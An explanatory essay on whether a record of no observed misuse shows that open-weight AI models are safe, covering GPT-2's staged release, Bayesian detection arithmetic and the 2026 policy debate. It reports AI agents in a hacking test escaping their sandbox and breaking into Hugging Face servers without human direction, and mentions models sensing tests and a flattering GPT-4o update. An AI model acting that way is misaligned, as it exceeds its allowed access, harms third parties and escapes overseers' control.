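# What a period without observed misuse shows about an open-weight AI model

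## Open-weight releases and the inference from a quiet record

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Misuse, meaning deliberate use of the model to cause harm, may or may not come to light. People have therefore long disagreed about what to conclude when a model has been public for a year or two and nobody has detected any serious misuse. Some take this quiet record as evidence that the release was safe. Others reply that it shows almost nothing, since harm can be hidden, slow to surface, or rare.

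### What weights are, and what changes when they are public

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what should follow. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, the weights, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

Companies that sell access to a closed model keep its weights on their own servers. Customers send text over the internet and get text back. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights on a public site. People often call the result "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. Open-weight releases have considerable benefits. An organisation with sensitive records can run the model on its own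 premises, researchers can study its internals, and speakers of languages that big companies neglect can adapt it. Advanced open-weight models trail the best closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Three consequences of publishing weights affect what a quiet record can show. The first is that users can remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they often add filters that screen inputs and outputs. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch the filters off. Removing the trained refusals takes more work, because the user has to fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) until it stops refusing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands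 of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the process onerous.

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. In a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, OpenAI (2024) said it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that were using two of its closed models. If the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without using OpenAI's systems.

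A developer cannot take back an open-weight release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then reverted to an earlier version after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and nobody can recall those copies. A model's quiet record therefore comes too late to inform the decision to release it, and is mainly useful as evidence about whether to release other models.

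### GPT-2, 2019

The first clear case of a developer reasoning from a quiet record is OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI's February 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, listed malicious uses the company could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI published only a much smaller version of the model and called the decision an experiment.

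The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard took the worry about GPT-2 more seriously than the many researchers who thought it was hype. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he estimated that an outsider could rebuild the full model for around 100,000 dollars, and was sure that somebody would use it maliciously. He thought the most likely culprit was a foreign power that could easily afford this. In his view, withholding the weights would delay misuse by a couple of months and leave smaller groups with fewer means of defence. His answer to whether OpenAI should publish was "Frankly, I don't know."

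OpenAI then released the model in stages: 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company watched for misuse in the meantime. The team sorted possible misusers into three groups by skill and resources: curious or ideologically motivated people with little skill, competent programmers who might build something like a spam tool, and "advanced persistent threats", which are highly skilled, well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers. To follow the less skilled groups, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It also talked to security experts and to policymakers in defence and intelligence. The team conceded that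 the most skilled group was notoriously hard to monitor and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting it.

On the forums, the team found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 after the February publicity. A few posted explicit plans, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Those taking part showed little understanding of machine learning. Nobody seemed to be sharing clearly malicious code, and the team found no large-scale misuse. In November some people were still discussing spam and phishing, but there was no sign that anyone was writing the code for it.

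The company had also given outside partners access to the larger versions. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that the resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each ideology. But nobody had seen an extremist group use GPT-2 this way. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August model and 6.07 for the May model.

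In November 2019 OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but cautioned that it could not be aware of all threats and that motivated actors could replicate such models without any release. By August it had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues also cite other grounds for publishing, including the model's beneficial uses and what the partners had learned. But looking back in 2024, OpenAI drew the inference directly, saying that it had not observed significant misuse effects and that this gave it the confidence to release the full weights. The quiet record seems to have lasted at least a while longer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that continued monitoring found fewer experiments with misuse and no successful deployments.

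### Four steps from "nothing seen" to "safe"

The argument that OpenAI made in 2019 has four steps, and each can fail while the others hold.

Inferring that little misuse happened because none was detected assumes that someone would have noticed it. Weiss in effect tested this assumption in late October 2019, shortly before the November release. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, he describes fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 model and having a program submit 1,001 invented comments to a US government website seeking public views on a change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. These made up 55% of all the comments received. According to Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019), the site at some point blocked one of the internet addresses involved, but the others continued undetected. Weiss then asked 108 people, whom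 he had first trained on easier examples, to tell the fake comments from the real ones. They were right 49.6% of the time, about the same as guessing at random. He withdrew the comments and published the result, so this was a demonstration and not misuse. Someone who wanted to sway the decision would have done neither, and it is hard to see how OpenAI's monitoring of forums would have detected the comments.

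A small number of observed misuse events does not by itself show that the rate of misuse is low. The rate is the expected number of events per unit of exposure, and exposure is the amount of opportunity for misuse, counted in years, users or attempts. A handful of users over a few months may do no harm even with a model that would do a lot of harm if more people used it. Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release, came to think that limited exposure had mattered a good deal in that case. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) argues that OpenAI had pictured misusers as sophisticated as itself, of whom there are very few, and that misuse at scale required interfaces simple enough for anybody to use.

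Whether a low rate of misuse means an open-weight model is safe depends on how bad each event would be and whether the rate stays low. The rate could rise because the weights remain public while tools improve and more people learn to use them.

The GPT-2 case relied from the start on inferring that the next model would be safe because the previous one was. When OpenAI was deciding in November whether to release the full model, the smallest version had been public for about nine months and the 774-million-parameter version for about three. The full model had not been public at all, so the quiet record covered only the smaller versions. OpenAI thought experience with the 774-million-parameter version, released in August, would carry over to the full model because their Cornell scores were close, at 6.72 and 6.91.

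OpenAI did not rely on the same record to release GPT-3's weights. In 2020 it sold access to the model instead, on the grounds that it could adjust access later if harmful uses appeared. Clark's account partly supports that caution. He writes that all the misuses OpenAI listed in 2019 did eventually happen, though mostly with much better systems released far later, and that as of 2024 they had mattered less than he and his colleagues expected. OpenAI did not release another open-weight language model until August 2025, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how, before release, staff fine-tuned the larger model for biological, chemical and hacking tasks, as an attacker might. They concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high capability.

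### An equation for the expected count

The first two steps fit into one identity:

**expected detected events = rate × exposure × detection probability**

Detection probability is the chance that observers notice a misuse event, trace it to the model and report it before the count. Suppose people misuse a model in a particular way four times a year on average, and the model has been out for nine months. The expected number of events is three. If observers detect half of them, the expected number of detected events is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If they detect one in twenty, it is 0.15, and the record will usually be empty even though the misuse is happening.

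To turn an expected count into a probability one needs an assumption about how events arrive. The usual one is that they occur independently and at a steady rate, in which case the number detected follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the chance of detecting none is $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the expected count. For $m = 1.5$ that is 22%, and for $m = 0.15$ it is 86%. (A shortcut called the rule of three runs the same calculation backwards, from zero events to a ceiling on the rate.)

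### How far quiet should move an opinion

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form it reads:

**odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio**

Odds of 1 to 1 correspond to a probability of 50%, and odds of 1 to 4 to a probability of 20%. The likelihood ratio here is the probability of a quiet record if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of a quiet record if it is safe.

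Suppose a model counts as "dangerous" if people would misuse it four times a year and "safe" if they would misuse it once every five years. An observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, and then nine months pass with no misuse detected. The misuse rates and the detection probabilities below are invented.

| Detection probability | Chance of quiet if dangerous | Chance of quiet if safe | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is dangerous, after nine quiet months |
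|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | 87% | 0.08 | 7% |
| 50% | 22% | 93% | 0.24 | 19% |
| 5% | 86% | 99% | 0.87 | 46% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

The same nine months without observed misuse are close to decisive in the top row and worthless in the bottom row. As long as misuse has some chance of being detected, the ratio stays below 1 and an empty record is some evidence, though it may be very little. Because exposure and detection probability enter only as a product, a longer period can make up for a low chance of detection. At 5% detection, it would take seven and a half years without observed misuse to provide as much evidence as nine months at 50%, and the rate would have to hold steady throughout.

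Two people who agree on every number in the table can also still disagree about whether the model is dangerous, because they started with different odds. With a likelihood ratio of 0.24, someone who started with odds of 9 to 1 that the model is dangerous still puts the probability at 68%, while someone who started at 1 to 9 puts it below 3%.

The table uses the same detection probability for both hypotheses, but a model may be dangerous precisely because it is useful to people who hide well. Suppose observers would catch only 1% of the misuse of a dangerous model, because state-backed groups commit most of it, but half of the misuse of a safe one, because amateurs do. The expected detected counts over nine months are then 0.03 and 0.075, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.05, so a quiet record very slightly raises the odds that the model is dangerous. A quiet record is reassuring only if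 a dangerous model would have produced more detected misuse than a safe one, which has to be judged separately for each kind of misuser. Solaiman and colleagues did roughly this in 2019. They concluded that threats from less skilled people were not as immediate as they had thought, and left open what sophisticated criminal groups and states might be doing.

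## The case that a quiet record should reassure

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models. Reports followed that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The technology industry responded on July 24 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of a model once they release it. But they want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", and they warn against "premature restrictions".

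Many of the signatories have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia gains from every new model that needs its chips. Anthropic, the most prominent company not to sign, sells access to closed models, so its position is at least as self-interested.

The letter contains no explicit argument from the quiet record. Two other pieces come closer to making one, and they supply most of the case. They are *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Ben Brooks, who used to lead public policy at the open-weight developer Stability AI, and *Model Panic*, from the think tank R Street.

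### Alarms that came to nothing

Brooks recalls that US legislators reacted with alarm to Meta's first Llama model in 2023 and to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025. Members of Congress repeatedly proposed allowing open release of advanced models only if they posed low risk. Yet in August 2025 Brooks still found "little evidence that open models are driving a material increase in catastrophic risk". Developers had kept releasing open-weight models in the meantime. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 18 key releases between February 2023 and August 2026.

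Jack Clark, one of the people who raised alarms, concedes part of the point. In reflections on GPT-2 quoted in *3rd June 2024* (Willison, 2024), he admits to "a poor record" of judging when harms will arrive, at what scale and how severe they will be. He calls this a big problem for anyone using imagined future risks to justify policy now.

Suppose several people had each estimated the probability that any one of those 18 releases would lead to a disaster, and none did. The calculation below shows how much less weight a mistaken forecaster should then get. It uses invented forecasts and treats the releases as independent.

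| Forecast chance of disaster, per release | Chance of 18 releases without one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0004% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

Someone who began with equal trust in the 10% and 1% forecasters should now favour the 1% forecaster by more than five to one. But someone who began evenly split between 1% and 0.1% has learned almost nothing, and should now give 46% to the 1% forecast and 54% to the 0.1% forecast.

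A quiet record is strong evidence against the prediction that publishing a model like Llama 1 or DeepSeek R1 would probably bring catastrophe within a year or two. It is also evidence against predictions that ordinary criminals would soon do enormous damage with such models. It is very little evidence against a warning of a 1% chance of catastrophe, or a warning about more capable models still to come.

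Some of the alarms were about something other than misuse. R Street calls DeepSeek R1 "a strategic shock", meaning that a rival country had caught up cheaply, and the absence of a disaster does not show that this worry was mistaken. The failed-alarms argument would be much stronger with a list of dated predictions and their probabilities, which neither Brooks nor R Street provides. The latest alarm is too recent to judge. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Anthropic argued in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model released in August, poses a major cyberattack risk.

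### Billions of downloads

A quiet record would prove nothing if it were short or if few people had used the models, but people have used open-weight models on a huge scale. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) cites an August report from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. The report counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models so far that year, 418 million of Google's and 227 million of Meta's. According to Constellation Research, the same report also counted 151,448 modified versions of Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day.

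If one Qwen download in a million had led to a serious and detectable crime, there would have been about 2,000 such crimes. A model that easily turned its users into effective criminals should have led to some of these crimes by now.

Downloads are a poor measure of exposure, though. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion weights, smaller than the full GPT-2, account for 83% of all downloads in the site's history. No model released in 2026 had made the top 25. Most downloads were therefore of models that raised little fear of misuse.

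Download counts can also understate use, because a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to any number of customers. *The ATOM Report* (2026) puts DeepSeek's cumulative downloads at 128.2 million, against 476 million for Meta. It also reports that two DeepSeek models handled up to 75.6% of the text counted in June 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. The argument depends on the number of attempts by people who meant serious harm and had a capable model, which nobody knows.

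### Effects too large to overlook

Crime totals may reveal a model's large effects even if, as critics object, investigators can rarely trace a crime to a particular model. Suppose the authorities record about 1,000 serious cyberattacks a year, and the number normally varies by 100 or so. If a new model caused another 1,000, everyone would see the rise, even if nobody could say which attacks involved the model. If the total stays near 1,000, then no model has doubled it, unless defences improved at the same time. But another 30 attacks would be too few to distinguish from the normal variation.

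This is probably the best reply to the complaint that misuse is invisible. It works for common harms that somebody counts well, and it sets a limit on how bad things can be without showing that they are good. (For rarer and more severe harms, some people add that smaller incidents would come first and serve as a warning, as Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.)

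The record is reassuring about the next release only if the steps set out earlier still hold. People who wanted to do serious harm must have tried these models, someone must have been likely to notice if they succeeded, and the next model must not be much more useful to such people. Enough time must also have passed for the harm to happen and become known.

Brooks gives a reason to doubt that the next model will be so similar to earlier ones. Brooks writes that the risks behind the frontier are "increasingly well understood", but that a frontier model's risks "may be novel and unfamiliar". Brooks still wants openness by default at the frontier too, but the quiet record alone cannot support that.

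### Help for defenders, and the Hugging Face intrusion

The signatories also claim that openness makes people safer. They write that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. Outsiders can also examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. An intrusion at Hugging Face in the same month gave them an example.

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult security problems. It had reduced the models' refusals and cut off direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by using software tools) reached the internet through a flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages. They then searched online for solutions to the test. On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials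 that users had left exposed. The next day, agents exploited previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by July 12 they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. No human had directed them to do this. An internal research model drove most of the activity.

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The company explains in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that it first tried leading closed models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not tell a victim from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight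 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

OpenAI (2026) confirmed on July 21 that its models were responsible for the attack, and that Hugging Face had already begun using open models to contain and reconstruct it when the two companies made contact. Wei's (2026) newspaper article, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, gives a more dramatic account in which GLM-5.2 stopped the attack. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with the forensic analysis but does not name the model that helped detect the intrusion.

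The defenders did benefit, but this is one case, and a closed model could have done the same work if its provider had approved Hugging Face in advance. OpenAI has since added the company to a programme that gives vetted defenders such access. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

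The incident also shows that keeping weights private does not make a model safe. The programmer antirez, who believes AI may soon be very dangerous, considers open weights the mildest of the risks, partly because he thinks the first serious accident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory. But this was an accident with closed models, so it is not evidence of how often people misuse open-weight ones. It also gives some reason to doubt that observers would trace such misuse. When Hugging Face published its account, it did not know whether the attacker's model was open or closed. That became clear only when OpenAI's investigators connected their own agents to the attack on July 20. If someone had run an open-weight model on private hardware, no developer would have had the records needed to make that connection. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon.

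R Street's second example is Claude Mythos, a closed model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic limited access to it to a small group of organisations in April 2026. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by coordinating older open-weight models. R Street concludes that restricting a model does not contain the capability. This is a fair argument against relying on restriction, but if defenders could get these results with open-weight models, attackers could too.

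Critics doubt that openness favours defence in general. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that the safety benefits of many people inspecting open-source software mostly do not carry over to model weights. Dario Amodei, who replied to the letter on July 27 in a statement for Anthropic as its chief executive, thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

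### Who has to prove what

Some harms of restriction are already visible. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, describes dissidents who need AI to plan protests or build tools, and who cannot risk a company handing their questions to a government. Brooks fears "digital feudalism", in which everyone rents essential technology from a few firms. R Street points to June 2026, when a US export-control order took two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide for 18 days. It argues that the shutdown helped Chinese competitors and taught foreign customers that Washington could switch off American AI. Clark, quoted by Willison, says that governments rarely give back a power once they have it.

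Because of these drawbacks, Brooks concludes that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. They should also give a risk estimate less weight when confidence in it is low. Brooks argues that people would not accept limits on speech or electricity without specific evidence of harm, and should not accept limits on AI without such evidence either.

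Amodei replies that whether open models add risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Amodei rejects a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good, but wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, because nobody can recall published weights once harm appears.

A rough calculation shows why the choice of rule matters. Suppose that withholding a model would cost society $1 billion, and that releasing it might lead to a disaster costing $1 trillion. If withholding would prevent the disaster (it would not if equally useful models were already available), it is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 0.1%. Eighteen quiet releases barely help distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. On the same evidence, Brooks's rule would then favour release, while a rule that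 put the burden of proof on developers would favour withholding. A burden of proof determines what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, but it does not make the quiet record more informative. Low confidence in an estimate of risk is also no reason to think the risk is small.

The two sides disagree less in practice than in their slogans. Brooks accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and a documented decision that accounts for known and foreseeable risks. The hard case is a model that shows a dangerous ability in those evaluations before anyone has used it to hurt people. Under a rule tied to "real and demonstrated harms", such a result may not be enough to stop the release.

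## The case that a quiet record shows little

People who think a quiet record shows little do not necessarily want to ban open-weight models. Anthropic, the most prominent company on this side, says it has never asked for a ban. Amodei wrote its July 2026 statement, which does not discuss the quiet record directly. Much of the argument for discounting the record is in an essay he published six months earlier, and the rest comes from other researchers.

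### Anthropic's position in July 2026

Amodei's greater fear is that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Open weights are irrelevant to this, since a government might train the most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open-weight models potentially carry more of this risk, because they are hard to guard or monitor and nobody can withdraw them. But stopping American companies from using Chinese models would not help, "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

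Amodei asks governments for three other measures. He wants them to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He also wants them to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, where a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, which costs much less than training from scratch. Finally, he wants them to require both open and closed models to undergo the tests he proposes for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He says the tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree because it does not want AI-made biological weapons either.

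Amodei disputes the open letter's claims about defenders and about openness making safeguards easier to develop, and he wants testing to settle both. By the same standard, Anthropic cannot assume that open-weight models are too dangerous, and Amodei mentions research, some of it Anthropic's, that might make them safer. He does not say what should happen to a model that fails the tests. Scott Alexander calls the statement ambiguous for a similar reason in Astral Codex Ten, noting that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

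### Rare motives

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, explains why a real danger might produce no attacks for some time. Very few people have had both the skill and the desire to cause mass death. Someone who could make and release a pandemic virus is probably a trained biologist with a good career to lose. Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, was an exception. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola, but lacked the expertise. Amodei fears that a capable model could supply that expertise to people who want to cause mass death but don't know how.

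He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as this becomes possible. He worries instead about the total risk over millions of people and a few years, because even if the motive is extremely rare, "it only has to materialize once".

Two years without an attack would be likely even if the danger were real, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model enables 10 million people to carry out a certain kind of attack, and each has a one in 100 million chance of doing so in any year. The expected number of attacks is then 0.1 a year. The chance of two years without an attack is 82%, but the chance of at least one attack in 20 years is 86%.

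The rate of misuse might also jump if the first AI-assisted attack inspired others, in which case the quiet years before it would be a poor guide to the years after. Amodei observes that murderers copy one another, and that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings later, with no change in technology to explain the shift.

None of this is evidence that the danger exists. Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that people who could carry out such an attack may not want to. Disturbed people may not have the patience for months of laboratory work, and a disease might infect the attacker and is hard to aim at chosen victims. If that is right, attacks will be rare because the risk is low. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", since motives can change and ideological terrorists are often patient. His case for acting anyway depends on what models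 can do and how many people an attack could kill, possibly millions.

### Nobody is watching

Less spectacular misuse might be common and still go unseen, since developers cannot watch how people use a published model. Casper and colleagues add that researchers struggle to learn how widely an open-weight model has spread or what people use it for. Tse and colleagues also call monitoring after release "methodologically underdeveloped". Several of them work for Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, so they have no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. Developers can build identifying signals into a model or its outputs, but these signals are harder to preserve when anyone can modify the weights.

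Misuse of closed models gives some idea of what observers of open-weight models may be missing. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* notes that AI companies can see from their usage data that people already try to use closed models for cyber and biological attacks. It would be surprising if such people had all ignored the models that nobody monitors. For this reason, Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of comparable closed models as an indirect signal. The comparison is rough because some attackers may prefer closed models for their greater capability or ease of use.

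Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so most of the risk from them comes from well-resourced groups. Such groups are likely to be good at hiding their misuse. A group could also remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for less skilled people to use.

Critics can reasonably say that the worst attacks are too rare to have happened yet and that lesser ones are happening unseen. But they cannot blame poor detection for the absence of a catastrophe, because people would notice a pandemic that killed millions, even if investigators never learned that a model had helped to start it.

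### How much of the record is relevant

The quiet record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, but for most of that time open-weight models were probably too weak to help much with the attacks that worry people most. By mid-2025, according to Amodei's essay, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might already be giving substantial help in several areas relevant to biological weapons, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success", so Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

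Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If the same lag holds in biology, open-weight models reached the mid-2025 level between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026. By December 2026, the relevant record would be only about 6 to 12 months long. At the invented rate of 0.1 attacks a year, the chance of seeing no attack in that time is 90% to 95%, even before allowing for the months an attacker would need to prepare.

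This estimate is rough, because the lag comes from general measures of ability and may be different for biology. The developers may also have been too cautious in 2025. In that case the dangerous level came later, or has not come yet, and the relevant record is even shorter. (For hacking and fraud, where weaker models may already be useful, more of the record counts.)

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the choice this leaves policymakers the "evidence dilemma." AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early, on weak evidence, may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be exposed to serious harm in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues do not recommend either course.

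Waiting for proof of misuse allows more damage when nobody can reverse a release. Suppose that misuse of a model does $1 billion of damage a year and takes two years to prove. The developer of a closed model can then shut it down, which limits the damage to $2 billion. An open-weight model remains available, and if it stays useful to attackers for ten years, it does $10 billion of damage. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but determined people can still find or keep a copy.

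More models would also come out during the wait. The 18 key open-weight releases that Lambert lists came about two and a half months apart, so nearly ten others would follow during a two-year wait for evidence about one model. Bengio and colleagues warn that small risks can add up even if each looks acceptable. If each release had an independent 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster across 18 releases would be about 9%.

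Supporters of open weights have their own reason not to wait for an incident. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, says that the dangers "may only become clear after a major misuse" and that such an incident could turn the public against openness.

Restrictions can be hard to reverse too. Amodei acknowledges that regulation commonly backfires and burdens people who doubt the risks and may be right. The permanence of a release therefore supports a delay better than a ban, because a developer can still publish a model after a few months of testing. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 in a similar way. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners evaluated the model first, other users then got access through Z.ai's servers, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Anthropic still considers the model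 a major cyberattack risk, so testing does not necessarily settle disagreements about whether a model is safe to release.

### Could anything count against this view?

If one quiet year proves nothing, supporters of open weights can fairly ask whether ten or fifty would. If no number of quiet years could weaken the view that open weights are dangerous, that view is not empirical. Supporters have more reason to suspect this because the warnings have shifted from one model to the next, from GPT-2 to Llama to DeepSeek R1. Amodei complains that sceptics of the danger have also changed their argument. He says that in 2023 they claimed models offered nothing beyond what was on Google, and later that models could not help with the whole process of making a weapon.

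The objection succeeds only against a critic who refuses to name a rate, or who says that nobody would ever detect misuse of any kind. At 0.1 attacks a year, if investigators traced every attack to the model, the chance of 30 quiet years would be only 5%. Those years would shift the odds by 20 to 1 towards the view that the risk is practically zero. Quiet years therefore do count against critics who name a rate, but too slowly to help with decisions about this year's models.

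Critics who discount the quiet record could still accept experiments that test for danger directly, and these could provide evidence much sooner. Researchers could remove an open-weight model's safeguards, give the model to novices, and compare their laboratory work with that of novices who have only a search engine. If the novices with the model did no better, Amodei's "doubling or tripling" would be wrong for that model. Tse and colleagues want developers to have experts fine-tune each model for harmful tasks before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If skilled teams tried hard and repeatedly failed to make a model dangerous, that should count as evidence too.

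The claims about motives and monitoring can also be checked. If companies searched their closed models' records and found hardly anyone seriously trying to make a biological weapon, the pool of would-be attackers would look smaller. If investigators could reliably identify which model was used in a set of staged attacks, critics would have to give more weight to future years without observed misuse.

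Amodei accepts the principle, writing in a footnote to his essay that an honest search for evidence must be able to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger". But in his July statement he does not specify what test result would be good enough. Until someone does, critics can dismiss each reassuring result, as they dismiss each year without observed misuse.

Published forecasts also help little. Andrew Dickson, who writes about open models on the forum LessWrong, complained in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"...* that the best-known scenarios ignore open models or "vastly" downplay them. Dickson (2026), in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, makes the same complaint about Amodei's essay, whose proposed defences mostly assume that a company controls the weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*,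 had replied that by 2028 governments would probably have far more advanced AI, which would catch any terrorists using an open-weight model. Dickson doubts that anyone could set up such surveillance in time. If Kokotajlo is right, however, the record could stay quiet for a long time because surveillance was preventing attacks, even though the open-weight models were dangerous.

Tests before release avoid that problem but have their own weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Many developers of open-weight models also do little testing designed for open release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for such testing and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family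 met all four standards, and most met none.

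## The middle view: compare with what was already available

Some researchers think both camps ask the wrong question, and that a decision about release should depend on the marginal risk, which is the risk that the release adds beyond what people could already do. A criminal who uses a newly released open-weight model might have managed just as well with an older model, a closed one or a search engine.

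Suppose criminals commit 50 frauds in a year with a new model, and 45 of those would have happened anyway with other tools. The release added only five frauds, so a long list of misuse is compatible with a small marginal risk. A short list does put an upper limit on the marginal risk. If people committed only two frauds with the model, it can hardly have added more than two. But this reasoning works only if investigators can trace frauds to the model. Otherwise they have to compare the total number of frauds before and after the release, which is much harder.

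### Six steps, with software flaws as the example

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, borrowing from how computer-security specialists analyse threats. Most of the 25 authors came from universities, but some worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. One of the harms they examined was automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses software to find exploitable flaws in other people's programs.

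1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers might be lone hackers, small groups or state-sponsored teams.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
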